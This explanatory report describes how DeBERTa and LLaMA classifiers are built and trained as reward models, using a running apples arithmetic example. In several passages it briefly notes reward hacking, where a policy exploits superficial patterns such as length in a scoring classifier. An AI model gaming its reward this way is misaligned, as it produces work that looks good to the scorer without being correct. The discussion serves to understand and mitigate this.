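# DeBERTa and LLaMA-based classifiers as reward models: how they are built and where their judgements are unreliable

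## What a reward model does and where it is used

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track how good a person would judge the response to be. Chatbot developers use these numbers in place of human ratings during post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that answers requests. Many reward models are language models with a different output layer. Developers take a network already trained on a large body of text, such as Microsoft's DeBERTa or Meta's LLaMA, and convert it into a classifier, which assigns a value to a text and does not generate text itself.

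This report uses one arithmetic question as an example throughout. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to Mark, buys 1 and shares what she has equally with her two siblings. How many apples does each person get? The short answer is correct: "12 − 4 + 1 = 9, and 9 ÷ 3 = 3, so each gets 3." The long answer restates the question, numbers its steps, explains every subtraction and also reaches 9, but then it divides by 2 because it leaves Jane out. That gives 4.5, and after remarking that half an apple is awkward, it wrongly concludes, in a friendly tone, that each person gets 4.

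The question comes from Skywork, a developer of openly released reward models, which pairs it with a right and a wrong solution of about equal length. Skywork's LLaMA-based classifier, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), scores the right solution 13.69 and the wrong one −9.19. A larger Skywork classifier, built on Google's Gemma, scores them 0.56 and −8.5. Both put the solutions in the correct order. The version here is harder for a scorer that responds to length as well as correctness, because the two now favour different solutions. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built a similar controlled test in *One Bias After Another*. For questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they generated a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded correct one (477 words), and measured how often a reward model scored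 each correct version above the incorrect one.

### What goes in and what comes out

A reward model takes a prompt and one response, joined into a single text, and returns one number as a score. For example, when given a question from someone just out of jail, OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2*, a widely downloaded DeBERTa classifier, scores a friendly reply higher than an insult.

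The network splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden vector. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each vector with information from the vectors of other tokens, so the vector for the final "4" in the long answer can depend on the two siblings mentioned in the question. The network gets its general language ability from pretraining, in which developers adjust its parameters on a task that needs no human labels, such as predicting the next word. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same parameters on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job.

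In an encoder such as DeBERTa, every token can attend to tokens on both sides of it. In a decoder such as LLaMA, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which suits the network to producing text one token at a time. Either kind can be made into a reward model by adding a score head, a small final layer that maps a hidden vector to the reward. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual arrangement as a standard text classifier that takes its score from the last token's vector.

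Preference pairs record human judgement. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the apples example, the short answer would be chosen and the long one rejected. Fine-tuning on many such pairs pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one.

This training uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. In *Rufus-Air*, an openly published post-training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one classifier over three public preference datasets. In the first, which came from an online chatbot arena, chosen responses averaged 17.06 and rejected ones 12.08. In another, with much shorter responses, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. The rejected responses in the first dataset scored far higher on average than the chosen responses in the other, but Chang and colleagues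 warn against reading anything into that difference. A score of 13.69 for an answer about apples is meaningful only when compared with the same model's score for another answer to the same question.

Reward models are used because training can produce far more responses than people could rate. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained small language models in runs of 60 rounds, with 1,024 new responses to score in each round. Each run produced about 61,000 responses in roughly three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. A person who spent one minute on each response would need about a thousand hours, and would have to start again for the next run because every run produces new text. With a reward model, people compare responses once, in advance, and the model learns from their judgements to score responses that nobody has rated. Zhong, Shen and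 colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, treat reward models as proxies for human preference. How well they can stand in for people depends a good deal on the use.

### Training, choosing and filtering

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, outlines how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tuned a language model on answers that hired labellers had written. They then trained a reward model to predict which of several answers the labellers would prefer. Finally, the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

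The language model in that last stage is called the policy. The reward model scores its responses, and training may change its parameters to raise those scores. Suppose a policy sometimes gives the short answer about the apples and sometimes the long one. Training makes whichever answer the reward model scores higher more frequent. If that is the long answer, the policy learns to write at length, even though the long answer overlooks Jane.

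Developers often put a brake on this process. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, who took a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters through all the stages, give the usual formula for the reward that the policy receives:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score. The symbol π stands for the policy, and π₀ for a frozen copy of it from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of π₀. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under π and its probability under π₀. The coefficient β scales the penalty for this divergence. If training has made some answer 1,000 times as probable as before, the logarithm is about 6.9, and with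 β at 0.1 that answer contributes a deduction of about 0.7, which a modest gain in score would not offset.

This KL penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to those it produced at the start of RLHF, which are also closer to the text developers usually train reward models on. It does not guarantee quality. Xu and Zubiaga used it and still found that their policies' outputs became longer and more repetitive after RLHF, though better overall. Yin and colleagues state the same objective but drop the penalty in their own runs by setting β to zero.

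Best-of-n selection uses the score without changing the policy. The policy produces n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If n = 2 and the candidates are the two apple answers, a reward model that favours length will discard the correct one. Best-of-n cannot help when all n responses are wrong, because it only selects among them. *CodeScaler* (2026) uses one scoring model for computer code both as a training reward and to help choose among candidate programs when the system is in use.

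A reward model can also filter the data used to train other models. To build its own training set, Skywork trained a preliminary reward model on three sources of preference pairs, scored a fourth source with it, and kept only the pairs in which the chosen response got the higher score. Skywork reports that this improved the final model's handling of safety questions and largely preserved its performance elsewhere. However, the method also discards pairs that are labelled correctly but that the preliminary model scores wrongly, so the final model is never trained on examples that might have corrected those errors.

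*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses the same practice in a research project. A LLaMA-based Skywork classifier scored five responses to each of 3,854 prompts, and the resulting order served as the ground truth for training. For 444 of the prompts (11.5%), at least two responses had exactly the same score because the classifier ran in a 16-bit number format too coarse to separate close values. The researchers dropped the ties and every prompt where neighbouring scores were close. This was a sensible precaution, but it also removed the cases in which a careful human opinion would have added most.

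Reward models can also be used with direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate scorer and no reinforcement-learning loop. Zhong and colleagues describe work in which a reward model picks the pairs.

### Classifiers, generative judges and rules

A scoring classifier is one of several ways to supply a reward. A simpler one for the apples problem is a program that extracts the final number and compares it with 3. The short answer gets 1 and the long answer gets 0, however friendly its tone. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, notes that the program gives the same result every time, costs almost nothing to run, and leaves no doubt about what it rewards.

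Rules are also brittle. The checker that Yin and colleagues used for mathematics accepts only an answer inside a designated box, so the short answer, as worded above, would score 0 because of its formatting. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to harder cases, such as proofs and answers with many equivalent forms. No rule of this kind exists for scoring writing such as a letter of condolence.

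A generative judge is a language model that receives a response with instructions for assessing it and writes its assessment as text. On the long answer, it might work through the steps, note that the division left Jane out, and end with a verdict of "incorrect". Writing this text takes extra time. According to *RLBFF* (2025), a scoring model needs about as much computation as generating a single token, while the generative model in the same study reasons through the task before answering yes or no. Training still requires a number, so the researchers use the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the reward. Other developers combine scalar and generative scoring in one system, as in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026).

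*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large Chinese model, describes training it with a combination of rules, scoring classifiers and generative judges. According to the report, rules are precise but cover only what can be expressed as a rule. Scoring classifiers give steady signals and make training efficient, but a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them, which is known as reward hacking. Generative judges are harder to exploit in this way, but their assessments vary more.

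### Where scoring classifiers remain in use

Rules and tests have largely replaced reward models in mathematics and programming. *What Broke & Why* advises making a task checkable wherever possible, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains that a policy has less room to game the reward when only verified answers earn it. Learned scores are now used mostly for open-ended conversation, where there is no reference answer for judging quality.

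Yin and colleagues compared a scoring classifier with a rule as the source of reward. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with the rule, and another on chat prompts with a LLaMA-based Skywork classifier. On a standard mathematics test, the two copies scored 79.8% and 79.2%, against 71.6% for the original model. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, the rule-trained copy won 29.9% of comparisons and the classifier-trained copy won 61.2%. A copy trained on the mathematics problems with the classifier won only 34.3%, so most of the gain required open-ended prompts as well as a learned reward. On a second conversation test, Arena-Hard, the copy trained on chat prompts still led by 77.0% to 62.8% after a correction for length and formatting. A language model judged both conversation tests, so it is unclear how far people would agree with the results.

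Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe uses a classifier only in the last of its eight training stages. The classifier is an open Skywork model built on Qwen3, a decoder family from Alibaba. Chang and colleagues put it last to shorten the time during which the policy could learn to exploit it, and they added a penalty for excessive length. The stage raised the win rate on difficult prompts in a newer edition of Arena-Hard from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%, while the other abilities they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. The classifier could not reliably assess prompts with complicated constraints or tasks that involve using tools, and training on a more varied set of prompts made scientific reasoning and instruction following worse. They therefore settled on 75,815 simpler conversational prompts.

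Some other projects now use generative judges instead of classifiers. The Swiss project behind *Apertus* (2025), a family of fully open models, used a LLaMA-based Skywork classifier, fine-tuned on 26 million preference pairs, to score responses on uncontroversial topics. In *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose language model instead rates each response from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt become a preference pair for DPO. This judge is something of a hybrid between a classifier and a generative judge, because it doesn't write out an argument and the project averages the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses a generative model, which compares each response with a fixed reference, but relies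 on rules and other verifiers where answers can be checked.

When these recipes name the classifier they use for scoring, it is a decoder. DeBERTa classifiers take less compute to run, and OpenAssistant recommends its own for RLHF, evaluating answers and flagging toxic ones. But Fein and colleagues include that model in their tests as an older comparison to four newer decoders from the LLaMA and Qwen families.

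## How an encoder and a decoder turn a text into one score

DeBERTa and LLaMA scorers differ mainly in which token's vector they pass to the score head, a choice that follows from the direction of their attention.

### The apples question in a DeBERTa scorer

OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback* is the model card for the DeBERTa classifier mentioned earlier. Its example code passes the question and the answer as two separate strings to the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. DeBERTa-v3's tokeniser has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so it usually keeps a common word such as "apples" whole and splits a rare one into pieces. It joins the two strings into one sequence, with a marker at the start, a separator after the question and another after the answer. DeBERTa-v3 has no other label for prompt and response, so only the separator shows where Jane's question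 ends.

According to Microsoft's model card, *deberta v3 large*, the network has 24 layers and a hidden vector of 1,024 numbers for each token. BERT, the 2018 encoder on which DeBERTa builds, adds a vector for a token's position to the vector for its content before the first layer, which mixes the two from then on. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, keep them apart and call the result disentangled attention. The attention score between token i and token j is

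A(i, j) = Q(i)·K(j) + Q(i)·Kʳ(δ(i, j)) + K(j)·Qʳ(δ(j, i))

Learned matrices turn each token's content vector into a query Q and a key K, and the dot product of a query and a key measures how strongly one token should influence the other. The superscript r marks queries and keys that come from a separate set of vectors, one for each relative distance. The distance from token i to token j is δ(i, j). For example, token i could be the "2" in the long answer's faulty "9 ÷ 2", and token j the word "siblings" in the question.

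- Content to content, Q(i)·K(j), compares "2" with "siblings" and ignores where they stand.
- Content to position, Q(i)·Kʳ(δ(i, j)), compares "2" with the distance to "siblings", whatever word stands there. This term can make a digit in a sum depend mostly on its close neighbours.
- Position to content, K(j)·Qʳ(δ(j, i)), compares "siblings" with the distance back to "2", whatever token stands there. This term can make a word matter more to tokens at some distances than at others.

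The network divides the sum by √(3d), where d is the length of the vectors, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. He and colleagues leave out a fourth term comparing positions with positions, because it adds little once positions are relative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, gives the example of a negation word directly before a verb, where both the word and its place matter. The survey still lists DeBERTa as a common starting point for reward models.

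Because attention runs in both directions, the question's vectors depend on the answer, and vice versa. For example, the vector for "siblings" in the question can include information from "9 ÷ 2" in the answer.

After the last layer, the scorer keeps only the vector of the opening marker. According to teaching notes from Calvin University, any other token's vector would mix information about the whole text with information about that token, whereas the marker is there only to represent the whole text. Fine-tuning can therefore shape the marker's vector into a summary of whatever the head has to predict. In the Hugging Face library, which most open reward models use, the DeBERTa head passes this vector through one more layer of 1,024 units and then combines the results into a single number.

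### What DeBERTa-v3 learns before fine-tuning

The first DeBERTa learned by filling in masked words. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) instead uses replaced-token detection, a task taken from an earlier encoder, ELECTRA. A generator, half as deep as the main network, receives a sentence such as "Jane has 12 apples and gives 4 to Mark" with some tokens masked, and guesses the missing tokens, perhaps putting "sells" for "gives". The main network, called the discriminator, receives the altered sentence and classifies every token as original or replaced. It therefore learns from every token, while a network trained to fill in masked words learns only from the masked ones. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the discriminator and no longer need the generator.

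The two networks share a table of token vectors. The generator's task draws the vectors of words with similar meanings together, but the discriminator's task pushes them apart because it has to tell "gives" from a plausible substitute. He et al. let only the generator update the table and gave the discriminator a separate correction to add to it. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the base-sized DeBERTa scored 86.3%. Replaced-token detection raised this to 88.8%, and the separate correction raised it to 89.3%.

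This pretraining is somewhat like learning to spot mistakes. If the generator turned "9 ÷ 3 = 3" into "9 ÷ 2 = 3", the discriminator would learn to flag the "2". But it is trained to detect replaced tokens, and the long answer about the apples has none. The "2" in that answer is consistent with the 4.5 that follows, so the error shows up only when the answer is compared with the question. A scorer has to learn from preference pairs that such errors should lower the score.

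### The apples question in a LLaMA scorer

Skywork built its 8-billion-parameter scorer on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to hold conversations. These conversations follow a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that show whose turn it is. In the apples example, the formatted text begins with a start marker, followed by a user marker, the question and an end-of-turn marker, then an assistant marker, the answer and another end-of-turn marker.

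LLaMA also uses relative distance, but computes it differently from DeBERTa. It rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so their dot product depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Its attention is causal, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The "2" in "9 ÷ 2" can draw on "siblings", but the vector for "siblings" is the same whichever answer follows.

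The final layer of an ordinary LLaMA model multiplies a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers by a matrix with one row for each of about 128,000 tokens, which gives every token a score as the possible next word. The classifier replaces that matrix with a single row of 4,096 weights. *Reward Auditor* writes the score as r = W·h, where h is the last token's vector and W is the row of weights. The 13.69 that Skywork reports for its correct solution is a sum of 4,096 products. The change also shrinks the network, from 8.0 billion parameters in the original Llama model to 7.5 billion in the Skywork scorer, according to *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026).

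The head has to use the last token because no other token can attend to the whole text. The start marker can attend only to itself, so a head attached to it would return the same number for every input. The last token is usually the end-of-turn marker, which is identical for the short and the long answer. Its vector differs between them only because it attends to the tokens before it.

Training strengthens this dependence on the final position. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a scorer from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 90% of Skywork's preference pairs and tested it on the rest. At the final token, it ranked the chosen response above the rejected one in 92.6% of pairs. When Nikulkov applied the same head halfway through each response, accuracy fell to 51.1%, about chance. Some of this drop may arise because some pairs differ little in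 their first halves, but most of it comes from the training, which scores only the final token and does not constrain the outputs at other positions. Nikulkov trained a second version with two extra penalties, one for distance between each intermediate output and the final score and one for jumps between neighbouring outputs. This version reached 84.7% at the midpoint and 92.5% at the end.

The ordinary scorer's output just after "9 ÷ 2" in the long answer would therefore be almost no help in detecting the error. In a similar test, Nikulkov gave both kinds of scorer a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The ordinary scorer's outputs fluctuated throughout, while those of the version with extra penalties fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered afterwards.

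### Wrong templates, padding and truncation

A scorer returns a number for any sequence of tokens, so a formatting mistake seldom produces an error message. For example, the instructions for Skywork's models warn that the tokeniser may add a second start marker to text that already has one from the chat template. Skywork's example code for its newer models removes the duplicate.

Leaving out the end-of-turn marker can do more damage. The head then takes the vector of a full stop or a word, from a position where it has had little or no training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how far a response's score fell when they paired it with an unrelated prompt, in standard deviations of the original scores. A large fall is desirable because the response no longer answers the prompt. With the correct template, the score fell by 3.60 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama scorer and 3.64 for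 ArmoRM, another Llama-based scorer. Without the end marker, it fell by 2.22 and 0.68. Skywork's model lost about two fifths of its sensitivity to the prompt and ArmoRM lost most of it, so the harm depends heavily on the model. The test doesn't show how many preference pairs would change order.

Padding can cause a different problem by making the classifier take a score from the wrong token. To score several texts at once, software arranges them in rows of equal length, filling the shorter rows with padding tokens. If the short apple answer takes 70 tokens and the long one takes 250, the short one needs 180 padding tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Llama*, the documentation for the library's LLaMA classes, the classifier takes the score from the last token in each row that is not padding. This works only if somebody has defined a padding token, and LLaMA's original tokeniser has none.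 Without one, the classifier uses the last position in the row, even if it is padding. The short answer's score would then come from a padding token, while the long answer, which has no padding, would still get its proper score.

Padding on the wrong side of the text can also make a classifier read the wrong token. Older code in the Hugging Face library found the last real token by counting the real tokens in a row, which works only when the padding comes after the text. With 50 padding tokens in front of 150 real ones, this method picks the hundredth real token instead of the last. Sun, in *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`*, corrected this in a biomedical decoder, the last of the library's decoder classifiers that still had the fault, and described its scores as "silently wrong". A DeBERTa head reads the first token, which is the opening marker when padding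 goes on the right but a padding token when it goes on the left.

Truncation, which cuts a text that exceeds a length limit, affects the two designs differently. When software cuts the end off a formatted text, a LLaMA head uses the vector of whatever token is now last. Causal attention makes this vector identical to the one at the same position in the full text, so Nikulkov's midpoint accuracy of 51.1% is also what to expect from responses cut in half. Shortening the response before applying the template at least restores the end marker. A DeBERTa head still uses the vector of the marker it was trained on, but that vector contains no information from the missing text. If the cut removes the last lines of the long answer, the scorer receives the friendly restatement of the question without the wrong result.

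Cutting the beginning of a text keeps the end marker but removes earlier context. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the final responses in 163 longer conversations with and without the earlier turns. When they kept only the user's last message, scores changed by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model. The average change for Skywork's Llama scorer was 0.78.

### Parameters, length and cost

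The table compares DeBERTa-v3-large with a scorer built on Llama 3.1 8B. The last two rows are estimates that assume two bytes per parameter and two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The operation count excludes the input embeddings, which the network only looks up.

| | DeBERTa-v3-large | Llama 3.1 8B scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 435 million, including 131 million for token vectors | 7.5 billion |
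| Hidden vector | 1,024 numbers | 4,096 numbers |
| Token that supplies the score | First | Last that is not padding |
| Usual length limit | 512 tokens | 16,384 tokens in Skywork's newer version |
| Memory for the parameters | 0.9 gigabytes | 15 gigabytes |
| Operations to score a 300-token text | 0.18 trillion | 4.2 trillion |

The LLaMA model therefore needs about 23 times as much arithmetic to compute a single score. The difference shrinks when many responses share a prompt. With causal attention, the prompt's vectors don't depend on the response, so a decoder can compute them once and reuse them, while an encoder has to recompute them for each response. For 16 responses of 100 tokens to a 400-token prompt, the encoder processes 8,000 tokens and the decoder 2,000, so the LLaMA model needs about six times as much arithmetic.

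The 512-token limit is partly a convention. *It's All in The [MASK]* (Clavié, Cooper and Warner, 2025) calls it the norm for most encoders trained to fill in masked words, and Keras' *DebertaV3Backbone model* uses it in an example configuration. DeBERTa can run on longer texts because its attention depends on the distance between tokens, and the original version treats all distances beyond 512 alike. Developers still need to fine-tune it on longer texts. The limit matters for ordinary answers. The padded correct solutions in the test by Fein and colleagues averaged 477 words, which together with a question will often exceed 512 tokens.

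Decoders can also be small scorers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained decoders of several sizes on the same 26 million preference pairs. On RewardBench, which measures how often a scorer ranks the better of two responses first, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 85.2%. Llama models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters reached 89.9% and 96.4%. The Qwen3 model takes little more compute to run than DeBERTa.

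### Heads that predict several attributes

A single score does not show why the long answer about the apples should rank below the short one. HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, contains separate human ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A head trained on these ratings has five rows of weights instead of one and multiplies the same final vector by each row to produce five scores. The long answer might then get 1 for correctness, 4 for coherence and 3 for verbosity. Developers can use one of these scores alone or add them up with weights they choose, such as a negative weight for verbosity.

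*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes ArmoRM, whose scores changed sharply when an end marker was missing, as a multi-objective model that predicts absolute ratings. ArmoRM combines its ratings for different attributes into one score, using a small additional network to weight them according to the prompt. Correctness can therefore count for more when the prompt is an arithmetic question than when it is a request for a poem.

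Training on ratings also ties the scores to the scale of 0 to 4, whereas training on preference pairs leaves them without a fixed zero. This matters when filtering a large collection of responses to many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models on helpfulness ratings, with and without the part of the loss that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating. Each model then selected the best 30% of responses across 1,123 new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with the full loss selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points higher on average than the other model's selections. But it was slightly worse at ordering responses to the same prompt, at 75.3% against 76.1%.

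The advantage is harder to establish among released models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had three scorers with attribute heads and three trained on pairs each select 454 of 1,512 responses. The selected responses had average human ratings of 3.28 to 3.33 for the attribute models and 3.20 to 3.27 for the pairwise models, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. But two of the three attribute models had been trained on ratings from HelpSteer, the dataset used for the test. The result also qualifies the earlier warning about comparing scores between prompts, because the pairwise models' scores were still of some use in this test for identifying which prompts had better responses.

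### PairRM

The scorers so far process one response at a time. PairRM, which Dongfu Jiang, Xiang Ren and Bill Yuchen Lin developed for their system LLM-Blender (2023), is a DeBERTa-v3-large model that takes the prompt and two responses in one input. Special markers precede the prompt and each response, and the head uses the vectors of these markers to score each response relative to the other. Attention also runs between the responses, so when both apple answers are in the input, the "÷ 3" in one can affect the vector for "÷ 2" in the other. This lets the model compare the answers directly where they differ, while a scorer that receives them separately has to detect any error in one without seeing the other.

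The format has drawbacks. PairRM allows 1,224 tokens for the prompt and 412 for each response, so it would cut off the ends of the longer answers in the test by Fein and colleagues. Comparing eight responses with one another takes 28 runs, or 56 if each pair is tried in both orders, while an ordinary scorer needs eight. The comparisons may also conflict, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which cannot happen when each response has its own score. A relative score is also awkward as a training reward, because a policy's response cannot be scored without another response to compare it with.

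### TinyRM and the masked word

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) also puts both responses into one input but doesn't use a score head. Its model, TinyRM, uses ModernBERT, a newer encoder that accepts about 8,000 tokens. The input contains an instruction, the two responses labelled 0 and 1, and a final sentence that names the better response, with its number masked. The model fills in the number. ModernBERT learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, so fine-tuning can reuse the existing output layer instead of training a new one from scratch.

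Pan first tried an ordinary score head on either the opening marker's vector or the average of all the vectors, then tried labelling every token as belonging to a chosen or a rejected response. Both approaches did worse than the masked-word method. Clavié and colleagues, who developed that method for general classification, found that it matched or beat an ordinary classification head on many tasks after fine-tuning. It worked much less well with older encoders such as RoBERTa, which they attribute largely to ModernBERT's more recent and varied training data. These results don't establish that DeBERTa scorers have the wrong head, and TinyRM's method would not transfer directly to DeBERTa-v3, because its discriminator learned to detect replaced words and has no layer for filling in masked ones.

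Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, and one model on all the data. In many runs, Pan kept the lower layers fixed to preserve what the network had learned about language. The best reasoning models also used DoRA, a method that restricts how much fine-tuning can change the weights.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three TinyRM specialists, 400 million parameters each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
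| One TinyRM model trained on everything, 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three smaller TinyRM specialists, 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Nvidia's LLaMA-based SteerLM scorer, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The reasoning specialist slightly outperformed a model 175 times its size, but Pan acknowledges that the comparison is unequal. TinyRM had both responses in its input, while RewardBench's official procedure scores each response separately, as does the Nvidia model. The overall figure of 86.4 also favours TinyRM because it assumes that each question has already been sent to the right specialist. The Nvidia model handles all three categories by itself, and the TinyRM model that does the same scored 75.6. Pan tried to merge the specialists by averaging their weights, but the merged model did not do well in every category.

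Chat was the weakest category for the specialists. Pan suspects that LLaMA-based scorers benefit from their base models' earlier training on conversations, and an extra round of such training did raise the chat specialist from 78.8% to 83.9%. The small decoders that Liu and colleagues trained are a more demanding comparison than the 70-billion-parameter model. Their 0.6-billion-parameter scorer, a single model that receives one response at a time, averaged 85.2%. That average covers four categories rather than Pan's three, and Liu and colleagues used far more preference data, so the scorer's lead over TinyRM's 75.6% reflects the training data as well as the architecture.

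## How preference comparisons train the scorer

A new score head starts with random weights, so its first scores for the two apple answers are arbitrary. Developers then train the head, and usually the network beneath it, on preference pairs. Most developers use a loss derived from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

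The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a score, and that the scores determine how often people prefer one response to another. If A and B are responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, which equals the log-odds of the preference, log(P / (1 − P)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.731, and a difference of 3 gives 0.953.

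Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt x with a chosen response c and a rejected response r′, that means lowering the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, r′))

where the logarithm is natural. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is the standard way to predict a yes/no outcome from numbers, and here the outcome is whether the person chose the first response.

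Suppose a half-trained scorer gives the short apple answer 1.2 and the long one 0.4.

| Case | Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers score the same | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Scores 1.2 and 0.4, short answer chosen | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 |
| Scores 1.2 and 0.4, long answer chosen | −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 |
| Scores 6.2 and 5.4, short answer chosen | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 |

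Reversing the label raises the loss by exactly 0.8, the difference between the scores. As the gap widens, the loss on a correctly ordered pair approaches zero, while the loss on a wrongly ordered pair keeps growing in proportion to the gap.

Developers can split a ranking of several responses into pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected four to nine responses per prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Four ranked responses give six pairs, and nine give 36.

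The formula assumes that a single score per response can account for everyone's choices. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer brief answers and 40 prefer detailed ones, the best-fitting score difference between a brief and a detailed answer is log(60/40), or about 0.41. The scorer then rates brief answers slightly higher, which matches neither group's preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model as only "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

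### Scores for different prompts

The last row of the table adds 5 to both scores and leaves the loss unchanged. The added amount could also vary by prompt. If c(x) is any function of the prompt alone, the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) predict the same preferences and have the same loss. For example, a scorer could add 20 to the score of every response to a request for a poem and subtract 20 from the score of every answer about Jane's apples without changing the loss on any training pair.

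These offsets are not random in a trained scorer, because the same weights process every prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the offsets carry any information. They had two small chat models write twelve extra responses to each prompt in a dataset with human ratings. They then subtracted the average score of each prompt's extra responses from the scores of its candidates, which removes much of the prompt's offset and keeps the order within each prompt. Finally, they kept the best-scoring 30% of all candidates. For all six scorers, the responses kept after the subtraction had lower human ratings than those kept using the original scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was largest for a Skywork scorer trained on pairs, for which the subtraction changed half of the selected responses.

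The offsets were therefore somewhat useful, but training on pairs alone is a poor way to learn them. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, the Bradley–Terry model selected responses rated 0.18 points lower than those chosen by a model that also learned each prompt's average rating.

### What a single pair changes

Let p be the probability that the scorer currently gives to the recorded choice. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to the chosen score and +(1 − p) with respect to the rejected score. Training moves against the derivative, so the pair pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal strength.

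If the short answer scores 1.2, the other scores 0.4, and the annotator chose the short one, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of 0.310. If the annotator chose the other answer, the magnitude is 0.690. When the scorer already puts the chosen answer 5 points ahead, the magnitude is only 0.007, so easy pairs soon contribute almost nothing to training.

In a LLaMA scorer, where the reward is W·h, one training step moves W in the direction of the difference between the two responses' final vectors:

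change in W = learning rate × (1 − p) × (h of the chosen response − h of the rejected response)

Features that the two vectors share cancel out. The scorer gives more weight to features that regularly distinguish chosen from rejected responses, whether those are correct arithmetic, a polite opening or numbered steps. The same loss also trains the rest of the network to produce vectors that are easier to separate. The loss does not distinguish the reason for a choice from differences that happen to accompany it. If annotators chose the short apple answer because it is correct, the scorer could reduce its loss by learning to reward either correctness or brevity. Training can distinguish the two only through other pairs in which the correct answer is longer.

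### Noisy labels

Annotators disagree and make mistakes, but the loss handles random mistakes fairly well. Suppose 90% of careful annotators would choose the short answer. The average loss is lowest when the short answer scores log(90/10), or about 2.2, higher than the other. If one label in five flips at random, the short answer wins only 74% of the time. The score difference that minimizes the average loss then falls to about 1.0, but the short answer still scores higher.

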